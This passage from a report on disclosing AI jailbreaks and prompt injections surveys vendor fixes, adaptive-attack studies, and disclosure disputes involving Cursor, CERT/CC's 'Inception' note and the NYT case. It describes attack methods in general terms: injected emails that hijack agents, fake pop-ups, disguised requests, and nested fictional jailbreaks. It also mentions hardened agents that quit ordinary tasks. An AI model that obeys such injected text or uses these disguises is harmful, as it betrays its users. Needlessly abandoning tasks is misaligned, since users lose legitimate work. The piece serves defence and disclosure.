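| Restrict what an agent may do | Fast for a setting, slow for a redesign | Any harm the remaining permissions allow | More confirmations, and fewer tasks the agent can finish |
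| Ban the account | At once, if the vendor can identify the attacker | New accounts, and attackers who never had one | Researchers and wrongly flagged customers lose access |
| Withdraw the model | At once | The same weakness in other models | Everyone loses the model |

### Quick fixes

Google uses "point fixes" for urgent attacks on Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) gives the example of a filter that removes text matching a set pattern. Such a filter takes effect sooner than retraining. David C warns against relying on these filters because an attacker can rephrase an injection in endless ways. They are most useful when an attacker sends the same email to thousands of people.

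Bans work best against someone who needs many tries from one account. David C recommends logging an agent's failed actions, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may expose them. But an indirect injection acts through the victim's account. If a job applicant hides instructions in a CV, for example, a ban would fall on the recruiter whose AI tool read it.

Withdrawing a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, stops every variant of an attack on it. Withdrawal does not work for a model with downloadable weights, because the vendor cannot recall the copies.

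### Retraining the model

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company retrains the agent in Atlas, its web browser, on attacks invented by another model. The attacking model writes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacking model revises its text and tries again. The attacking model can also read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. One attack it produced was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

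Training on more attacks does not always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and then tried three new attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

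A gap of eight tasks could be due to chance, but the larger collection also did worse in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think this collection contained thousands of rewordings of a few tricks. Their method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. With this method, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen as known weak spots.

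Retraining can also make an agent too cautious. Zorz notes that agents hardened with standard methods may learn to quit whenever data looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task. The researchers avoided this by training the agent to check whether each action served the user's request. It then completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%.

### The safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers also block a wide safety margin of probably harmless requests, so many small bypasses produce nothing dangerous. Anthropic's diagram of this margin orders cybersecurity requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Looking for software flaws is in the ambiguous middle, and building a chain of exploits is at the harmful end. The classifier starts blocking well before the ambiguous requests, and the margin is the set of probably harmless requests between that point and the ambiguous ones.

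A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier but reaches only this strip, or sometimes the ambiguous requests. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones reach the dangerous requests on the right. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks and few serious ones. If the margin is wide, making a request look slightly safer than it is will probably gain the attacker little.

The classifier's safety margin gives less protection against a technique that completely hides what a request is about. A well-disguised dangerous request can look like a clearly harmless one, which the classifier would allow however wide the margin was.

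Testers found disguises of this kind that got past Anthropic's older classifiers, which checked requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes some attacks that scattered a dangerous request through harmless material and others that had the model answer in code words. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 to the new one, about half the rate.

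The disguises also made the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another. A classifier can therefore make a jailbreak less useful even when it fails to block it, although the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that harm the answers less.

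### What classifiers cost ordinary users

A better classifier can be harder to fool and also flag fewer harmless exchanges. Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23%. The version Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05%. It also needed much less added computation, because a simple check screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a more demanding check. At a rate of 0.05%, a million harmless exchanges would still produce about 500 false alarms.

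Anthropic accepted far more false alarms in biology for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model in June, to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. People who asked about their symptoms or lab results got an answer from a weaker model.

Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, retraining it and checking that it still caught harmful requests. In August, Anthropic reported that the update had cut these switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still blocks work on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers cannot use it for much of their research. A vendor can quickly broaden what its classifier blocks after an alarming report, but the biology case suggests that safely narrowing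 it again takes much longer.

### Restricting what an agent may do

Limits on an agent's actions can work regardless of how an attacker words the injection. Gavish lists user confirmation, removal of unsafe links, and rules on which tools an agent may use in sequence. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so an attacker cannot disable them by manipulating the model.

David C recommends a stricter rule, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant summarising a stranger's email could not forward the user's files, because the stranger has no right to them. The drawback is that people want an assistant that can read an email and act on it. According to The Record, the idea's author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

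Meta's "Rule of two" is a compromise that lets an agent use only two of three abilities in a session without human approval: reading private data, reading untrusted material and communicating with the outside world. Poireault reports that Fogel, the Pillar Security researcher, told the June conference that the rule reduces the damage but that attacks have worked on agents with only two of these abilities. For example, an agent that cannot send anything out may still be able to delete the user's files.

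OpenAI recommends keeping the Atlas agent logged out of websites where possible. This protects the user's accounts, but a logged-out agent cannot deal with their email. OpenAI also advises against broad instructions, such as telling the agent to take whatever action the inbox requires, though many people would want an agent to do that.

### Can vendors eliminate jailbreaks and injections?

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) all doubt that a complete fix is possible, though none offers a proof. Gavish of Google writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI compares injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. David C of the NCSC writes that injection may never be fully mitigated in the way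 SQL injection can be. These statements suit the three vendors because they lower customers' expectations, but the NCSC does not sell models.

The strongest evidence comes from adaptive attackers, who study a defence and revise their attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The adaptive attacks broke most of them over 90% of the time:

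- Two defences that used extra prompting to keep the model on the user's task let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive ones.
- For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- Three of four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

The results were similar a year later for agents that use websites. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, put ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, on mock websites. The pop-up's button led to a page or file the attacker controlled, but the address of that page or file did not appear on screen. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to improve the pop-up. Agents entered login details, granted permissions or downloaded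 the file about 92% of the time, averaged across the defences.

Both studies gave attackers more information than most real attackers have. They show that the defences they tested can be broken, but not how often criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence by itself, whereas vendors combine several.

Leading models have done much better in public competitions, though none has been perfect. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

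Newer models have improved further. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Months earlier, according to VentureBeat, attackers given 200 tries had broken Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface 57% of the time, even with safeguards. The tests differ, so these figures do not measure the improvement exactly. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, which would be enough for an attacker who can reach thousands of people.

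Jailbreaks have become harder too, at least where vendors have worked on them. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two models released six months apart. The second took an expert about 40 times as long to jailbreak for help with biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. AISI had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, but FAR.AI later failed to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits the trend.

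Whether testing finds a jailbreak depends on who does the testing. Cunningham and colleagues report that no participant in their bounty found a complete universal jailbreak for one version of the classifiers. Experts outside the bounty then found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final version withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing, which is good evidence that breaking it takes a lot of work but cannot prove that it is impossible.

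### How anyone can tell that a fix worked

After the sudo patch, Mirch's script no longer worked, the reason was visible in the changed code, and other users could check their version number to see whether they had the fix. When a jailbreak stops working, the vendor knows only that one technique now fails, or mostly fails, as with the 99% figure for Fable 5. Nasr and colleagues write that the best a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

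A software patch does not guarantee that a program has no other flaws, as Anthropic points out in a footnote to its June post. But programmers can sometimes remove a whole class of flaw. David C notes that SQL injection is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, but nobody has found an equivalent for language models.

A vendor can still give a reporter better evidence than the word "fixed". Google runs the same simulated attacks with and without a new defence, and also tests the defence on attacks kept out of the training data. A useful reply would state how often the original technique now works, how often new variants work, how many attempts were made with each, and how many more harmless requests the system blocks than before.

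Researchers can check some fixes for AI products the same way they check other software fixes. If Anthropic let Claude's sandbox contact only the logged-in user's account, as Rehberger proposed, he could test the fix by trying to upload a file to another account. The upload would fail however he worded the injection.

### Whether to collect reports that nobody can fully fix

Some vendors reject reports because they cannot patch the flaw. Anthropic answered Pliny partly by saying that the weakness was long-standing and common to nearly all models. Yet its draft severity scale allows it to raise a jailbreak's level when no fix is available soon. Raising the level makes more sense for users, because a flaw that will remain open puts them in more danger.

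Vendors have a practical reason to limit which reports they accept. If more attempts keep producing more successful attacks, a bounty that pays for each one could go on paying indefinitely, and Zorz's example suggests that thousands of near-duplicates may not improve the model. Vendors can also find attacks themselves. OpenAI says its attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in outside reports or its own human testing.

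But people still find attacks that automated tools miss. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers collectively broke all of them. A vendor also cannot tell whether a report describes a new technique until someone reads it. Google collects new attacks from its bounty programme, its own testers and social media. It reproduces each one, checks it for duplicates and records it in a catalogue. It then generates variants to retrain its defences, so one report can help block attacks that the reporter never tried.

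Competitions let vendors collect attacks at a capped cost. Dziemian and colleagues describe one with a $40,000 prize pool, which works out at less than $5 per successful attack. The organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, and AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, the full set. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times. Reflection, which makes the Beam model, and other AI companies are co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for injections against real agent products, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

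Because there is no complete fix, a vendor can fairly decline to pay for every rewording of an attack or to promise a patch by a certain date. It still has good reason to read each report, because a partial fix can increase the time an attack takes from ten minutes to seven hours, and the vendor needs to know which technique to work on.

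## Unanswered reports, publication and coordination between vendors

A reporter who gets no reply can try another address at the same company, ask the bounty platform to step in, take the report to an outside coordinator, or publish. For software flaws, the option of publishing makes the others more effective, because the vendor knows the flaw may become public if it ignores the report. People who report jailbreaks have less leverage, because publication gives users no patch to install and a prompt that embarrasses one vendor may also work on its competitors' models.

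### When the vendor does not answer

Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, so an unanswered report may simply have gone to the wrong one. A report can also get an irrelevant reply. Mindgard, the security firm that found the Antigravity backdoor, says it told Anthropic in April 2026 about a way to make Claude give forbidden instructions, and received a form reply about a banned account.

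One possible explanation is that the testing had led to a ban and Anthropic's systems classified the message as an appeal. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports but not emailed jailbreaks, so a form reply would not have broken its policy, but Mindgard could not have told from it whether anyone had read the report. The HackerOne programme and monitoring team that Anthropic announced in July should make such a mix-up less likely, at least for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

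An outside coordinator may know whom to contact at a company that ignores reports from strangers. In the United States, the main route is the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform that Carnegie Mellon University hosts and the cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* says reporters can stay anonymous by registering with an email address and username that do not identify them. It also quotes a legal definition of a vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that could help defeat a "security control". A jailbreak arguably fits that definition if a model's refusals and classifiers count as security controls.

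Organisations that build or use AI can also voluntarily share security information with CISA and its partners, as the agency's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) explains. This channel is less suited to an individual who finds a jailbreak.

### The flaw in Cursor

Mindgard had another long wait with Cursor, the AI coding tool, over an ordinary software flaw. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* states that the attack needed no prompt injection, jailbreak or manipulation of the model.

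When a user opened a project in Cursor on Windows, Cursor looked for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, in several places, including the project's folder. An attacker could put a malicious program named git.exe in that folder, and Cursor would run it without asking the user. Mindgard demonstrated this safely with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator. Cursor kept opening calculators for as long as the project stayed open.

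The main events, according to Mindgard unless another source is named, were as follows:

- **15 December 2025:** Mindgard found the flaw and reported it to the email address in Cursor's security.txt file. When no confirmation came, it sent follow-ups and asked publicly for a contact at the company.
- **The following months:** Cursor's head of security replied that an automation failure had kept the report from entering HackerOne, and invited Mindgard to the company's private bounty. Mindgard submitted the report again, and the programme closed it as "Informative" and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the flaw and confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard then asked for news several times, through HackerOne and from Cursor's leadership, and heard nothing.
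- **14 July 2026:** Mindgard published the details, 211 days after its first report.
- **17 July:** The flaw received a public CVE record, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute. MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.
- **August:** Cursor announced a fix and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

Mindgard sells AI security products and benefits from attention to flaws like this one, but Cursor did not dispute its account of how the tool behaved. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* argues that the flaw fell outside the bounty because customers share responsibility for what they bring into the tool, including code, prompts and other software. The company said the risk was limited because the attack worked only on Windows and only if the folder already contained a malicious file with exactly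 that name. It pointed customers to Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Cursor accepted blame for not telling Mindgard its decision promptly.

Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* replies that developers open unfamiliar projects every day and expect to be able to look at the code without running it. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features that people use Cursor for. Mindgard also listed several Git tools that once had the same kind of flaw, which their developers treated as a vulnerability and fixed by making the software look for Git only in trusted places.

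Mindgard has the better argument. Anthropic could at least say that users of its desktop extensions had chosen to install a tool that runs commands, whereas Cursor's users had only opened a folder. Cursor eventually made the kind of repair Mindgard had described, so it was clearly able to fix the problem. Mindgard also usefully distinguishes a bounty's scope, which determines whether a reporter gets paid, from the vendor's duty to protect its customers. Cursor was free not to pay for the report, but it still had a duty to fix the flaw.

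It is less certain that publication caused the repair. A customer's post on Cursor's forum, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, mentions press reports in which Cursor said it had "addressed" the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. Mindgard wrote that the latest version it had tested was still vulnerable. Both statements could be true if Mindgard had tested a slightly older version. Even if the 13 July date is correct, Cursor took almost seven months to act on a flaw that was easy to demonstrate.

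Publication also helped users by telling them how to protect themselves. Mindgard advised companies to block programs with that name from running in project folders, and advised individuals to open unfamiliar projects only on an isolated virtual machine. The customer who posted on the forum said their security team had suspended use of Cursor. The team struggled to lift the suspension because Cursor had not published an advisory that linked the fix to a version number. Cursor confirmed to the customer that the code had changed and called the criticism of its communication "fair feedback".

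### Why a threat to publish a jailbreak works differently

Mindgard's advice to Cursor's users has no equivalent for most jailbreaks. If a chatbot will give out instructions for a weapon, the people at risk may never have heard of the product, and its ordinary users can't make anyone safer by changing a setting or not using it for a month.

A published jailbreak is also easier to misuse than many published software flaws, because anyone with access to a chatbot can paste in a prompt. Mirch's notice about sudo, by contrast, came out with a patch, and an attacker still needed an account on an unpatched machine.

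A company that runs its own model can also react faster, because it can block a published prompt the same day, whereas Cursor had to persuade its users to install a new version. Publication is therefore more likely to get one wording blocked than to get the underlying weakness fixed. Once the published prompt stops working, the vendor is under much less pressure, even if a reworded version still works.

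A reporter who sets a deadline such as Project Zero's 90 days also assumes that the vendor has a fix to finish. If the vendor considers jailbreaks out of scope, or says that no model can resist them completely, it will have nothing new ready by day 90. The reporter then has to decide whether publishing would do any good, instead of waiting for the date.

Vendors of hosted models also have more power over testers, because they can close a tester's account. A tester who joined a private bounty may have signed away the right to publish at all.

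Publicity can still get a vendor to act in some cases. Anthropic accepted Johann Rehberger's report about Claude's file interface after he had published it, and Google reopened Mindgard's report about Antigravity after the firm published its findings. Both flaws had clear victims. A reporter with a jailbreak that produces dangerous text has less leverage, especially if the vendor can answer, as Anthropic did to Pliny, that the text was already public.

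### Two jailbreaks that worked across many companies' models

In 2025, by contrast, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak through a coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), also known as VU#667211, describes both. Kuzsmar's jailbreak, named "Inception", had the model imagine one fictional scenario inside another until it stopped applying its safeguards. Liddle's had the model explain how it should not answer a request, and then alternated between ordinary and forbidden questions.

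Inception worked on products from eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral. Liddle's technique worked on products from all but Meta. The wording hardly had to change between models, which the coordinator took as evidence that many AI systems share a weakness. The coordinator rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but wrote that their reach across so many services increased the risk.

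The coordinator contacted the companies over about a month and published the note on 25 April 2025.

| Company | Date notified | Notice before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 days | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 days | None received |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 days | None received |
| X | 8 April | 17 days | None received |

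The note has no entry for Microsoft, although it lists Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks. X had about a third as much time as the companies that were notified first. For a software flaw, 17 days would be very short notice, though a company can retune a filter on its own servers in less time.

DeepSeek was the only vendor with a statement in the note. The reporter's example had apparently included what looked like the model's system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek replied that these were "hallucinations of the large model" and that nothing had leaked. It therefore considered the matter a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", and said it would keep improving the model's protections.

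DeepSeek could check whether the supposed system prompt was real by comparing it with the actual one. But this answers only the claim of a leak. A model that invents a system prompt may still give real instructions for making a drug, and DeepSeek's own description accepts that someone had got past its restrictions. The note nevertheless records DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, while its list of affected products includes DeepSeek. The two entries are consistent only if a jailbreak does not count as a vulnerability, which was the point in dispute.

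It is also hard to tell what the other companies did. According to the note's section on solutions, various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the entries for six of the seven companies record that no statement had arrived. Some of those six may have replied informally or changed their models without saying so. Readers cannot tell which services became safer between 6 March and 25 April.

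The coordinator warned seven competing companies and published the reporters' findings with their names, which neither man could easily have done alone. But it could not make the companies explain themselves, and most did not.

### When several vendors share the same weakness

Miller could fix sudo once for everybody because every affected computer ran versions of the same code. Copilot and Gemini run different models on different companies' servers. The same jailbreak can still work on both, which researchers call transfer. This probably happens because the companies train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways. Each vendor then has to find its own fix, test it on its own model and accept that the fix will wrongly block some requests.

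Vendors will not all finish blocking a technique at the same time. If each of eight companies independently has an 80% chance of blocking it within 50 days, the probability that all eight do so is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A coordinator who publishes on a fixed date will usually leave at least one company exposed, but waiting for the slowest company leaves the public uninformed for a long time.

A vendor's decision to publish details of a jailbreak also affects other vendors. If Anthropic blocked a jailbreak and then explained in detail how it had worked, attackers could try the technique on Grok or Gemini. Software developers have met similar problems with flaws in shared components and standards, and CERT/CC researchers have written a formal protocol, called Vultron, for cases that involve many parties. But those cases usually have a common component to repair, or at least a common design for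 the repair, whereas vendors of language models can share a description of the attack but not a patch.

Private bounties make coordination between vendors harder. If a tester finds a jailbreak for ChatGPT under a non-disclosure agreement and suspects it also works on Claude, warning Anthropic may break the agreement. Secrecy then protects the vendor that paid for the report but leaves its competitors' models exposed. The terms of Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks are better because they allow reporters to tell other affected vendors.

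DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral have all released models that anyone can download, and a vendor cannot fix the copies on other people's computers. It can release a better version, but many users will keep the old one because it works, they have built a product around it, or they never hear of the problem.

A small company might use a downloaded model to sort customers' emails and look up their orders. If someone publishes the text of a working prompt injection, large vendors may block it within days, but it could keep working on this company's system for years. An attacker would only have to send an email. The company's customers, whose addresses and orders are at risk, have no way of knowing which model it uses.

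Publishing a jailbreak adds limited danger, because people who run a downloaded model themselves can often retrain it to stop refusing, so the prompt gives them little extra. It matters more to people without that skill, and to businesses that offer an old model to the public through a website.

Reporters can reduce these risks by publishing the finding without the prompt. A useful notice would include the kind of technique, the models tested, the success rate, the dates of the reports and the vendors' replies. The CERT/CC note roughly followed this approach, describing both jailbreaks in general terms without printing a working prompt. Even a general description helps some attackers. Readers also have to take more on trust, though a reporter can partly address this by giving the full technique to a coordinator, who can confirm that it worked.

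### Standard reports and wider disclosure programmes

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and many of the same colleagues, proposed three changes:

- Researchers should use a standard report for AI flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct while testing, so that vendors can reproduce and sort reports more easily.
- Vendors should run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and include a legal safe harbour.
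- The industry should build shared infrastructure that passes a report to everyone the flaw may affect.

In VU#667211, the coordinator did by hand much of what the third proposal describes. The second depends on each vendor's rules on scope.

Organisers at the DEF CON hacking conference tried a similar approach in 2024. Participants received documents describing a model's purpose and what counted as a flaw, and had to submit statistically sound evidence. An independent panel settled disputes. The exercise showed that such a process can work for an event with clear rules, but it did not require any company to change a product used by millions of people.

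### FLARE-AI

The FLARE-AI system is an attempt to build the standard report and the shared infrastructure. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The existing systems varied widely. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields, while one run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had 53. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. Nine offered a way to make reports public and eight had a process for sharing them, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with their competitors. Recipients said they needed to know whether a reporter had published a flaw or was about to, but only the forms from CERT/CC and Google collected this information.

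FLARE-AI's form begins by asking whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, whether the flaw has already caused harm, and whether someone could exploit it on purpose. If the flaw involves such material, the system does not accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the material can be a crime, even as evidence. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this. The other two answers determine the flaw's category. For example, a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused would be a vulnerability, while a chatbot that might give bad medical advice by accident would be a hazard.

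The form then shows the reporter only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. The form also shows the product's usage policies, so the reporter can point to the rule the model broke.

FLARE-AI produces each report as a file that both people and software can read. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients they choose from dozens of AI developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. If they name a model, FLARE-AI adds the model's developer and other relevant bodies to the list. It sends the report to official email addresses or directly into the recipients' systems. By default, it does not keep a copy, which avoids a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

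With such a system, Kuzsmar could have reported Inception to every affected company at once instead of filling in a separate form for each. He would still have had to find out which models it worked on. He would also have had to choose the recipients carefully, because some of the databases exist to make problems public, and every extra copy of a working prompt could leak.

FLARE-AI is only partly in operation. The form is a public demonstration, and its code is open for others to use. When the paper appeared, several organisations had committed to connect to the routing system. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found. These tests revealed unclear terms and missing "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

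Better delivery would have solved only part of Mindgard's problem with Cursor. It might have prevented the early failure, when the report never entered HackerOne, but Mindgard still waited months for an answer after Cursor had the report and HackerOne had reproduced the flaw. FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw, but the companies that receive them keep their own rules on scope, so a vendor that excludes jailbreaks can still reject a well-organised report.

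### The US government's clearinghouse

The US government has also set up a system for sharing reports, although for a different purpose. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The same order also set up the voluntary scheme for early access to new models.

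The executive order created a cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with voluntary help from AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* lists the clearinghouse's tasks as coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities, confirming them, deciding which to fix first and distributing patches.

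The White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, the same day Mindgard published the Cursor flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate repairs, without the power to order companies to make them. The government had not yet said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive reports. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part.

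In August, CISA and the Treasury launched one part of Gold Eagle, software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. The law firm Wiley notes in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure programmes. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought that the government had promised too much but that the project could help organisations decide what to patch first.

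Officials and journalists often call the subject "AI vulnerabilities", which is misleading. Gold Eagle handles software flaws that people find with the help of AI, and the descriptions of its work do not mention jailbreaks. It could accept a report like the one about the Cursor flaw, which was in ordinary code and could be removed with a patch. The trick that Mindgard says it used on Claude fits much less well, because Gold Eagle's task is to get patches to users and there is no patch for a jailbreak.

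A jailbreak report could still go directly to VINCE, and VU#667211 shows that CERT/CC has been willing to coordinate one. Gold Eagle might help indirectly by handling duplicate software reports so the staff don't have to. It could also delay jailbreak reports rated low in severity if it attracts too many new reports that take priority.

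## Accusations of deflection and bad faith

When vendors and reporters disagree about a flaw, they often question each other's motives. Vendors have accused testers of hacking a product, faking their research or manufacturing a situation no real user would meet, but none appears to have publicly called a jailbreak report a "deflection", meaning a diversion from some other matter. Reporters accuse vendors of obstruction and of playing down their findings.

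### OpenAI's claim that The New York Times "hacked" ChatGPT

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models. Exhibit J of its complaint contained 100 examples in which GPT-4 apparently reproduced several paragraphs of Times articles. The argument that followed resembles many disputes about jailbreaks, although the Times took its evidence to court instead of reporting a flaw to OpenAI.

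In a motion to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) wrote that "the Times paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said this person made tens of thousands of attempts, used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use to exploit a bug, and fed the model parts of the articles they wanted it to reproduce. OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024).

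Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports that the Times called OpenAI's hacking accusation "as irrelevant as it is false" and said it had given the model only the first few words or sentences of its articles.

OpenAI and the Times agree that the prompts contained text from the articles. OpenAI also described the behaviour as a bug that it had "committed to addressing", so it accepted that the model had a flaw while accusing the Times of exploiting it. The number of attempts matters for judging how often an ordinary user would see copied articles, but much less for judging whether the model had memorised them, because a model is very unlikely to produce several exact paragraphs by luck, however often someone tries.

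In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed the publishers to pursue a claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to copyright infringement by users. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes Stein's view that the examples, together with publicised cases, supported "a plausible inference of copyright infringement by third parties". The article reports no finding on the hacking claim. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a case, so the ruling did not settle how the Times had obtained its examples.

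The publishers later dropped the contributory claim because of a Supreme Court decision in another case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). That reason was unrelated to the quality of Exhibit J.

In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI still accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation". In March 2026, two years after making the accusation, it was asking the court for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI may have taken its original figure from its own logs, but the Times's records would help the court check that figure.

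The publishers also sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI, partly to rebut the hacking claim, according to The Star's *OpenAI fights order to turn over millions of ChatGPT conversations* (2025). OpenAI objected that this would expose users' private conversations, 99.99% of which had nothing to do with the case. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld the order to produce them.

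OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 833,000, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The expert also sent the models more than 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested. These figures come from OpenAI's summaries of the evidence. They support its argument that people rarely get articles this way, but they don't show that the examples in Exhibit J were false.

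The publishers also dispute the sample. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of telling the court that it could not readily search its training data and chat logs when it had already done so. They also accuse it of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, and want the judge to stop it from relying on the sample of 20 million. OpenAI says it was protecting users' privacy when it resisted their demands, and accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. The motion was still pending in September 2026, according to PPC Land. In *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), Axios expected Stein to decide in the following months whether the case, or key parts of it, should go to trial.

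### Tests that vendors called fake or manufactured

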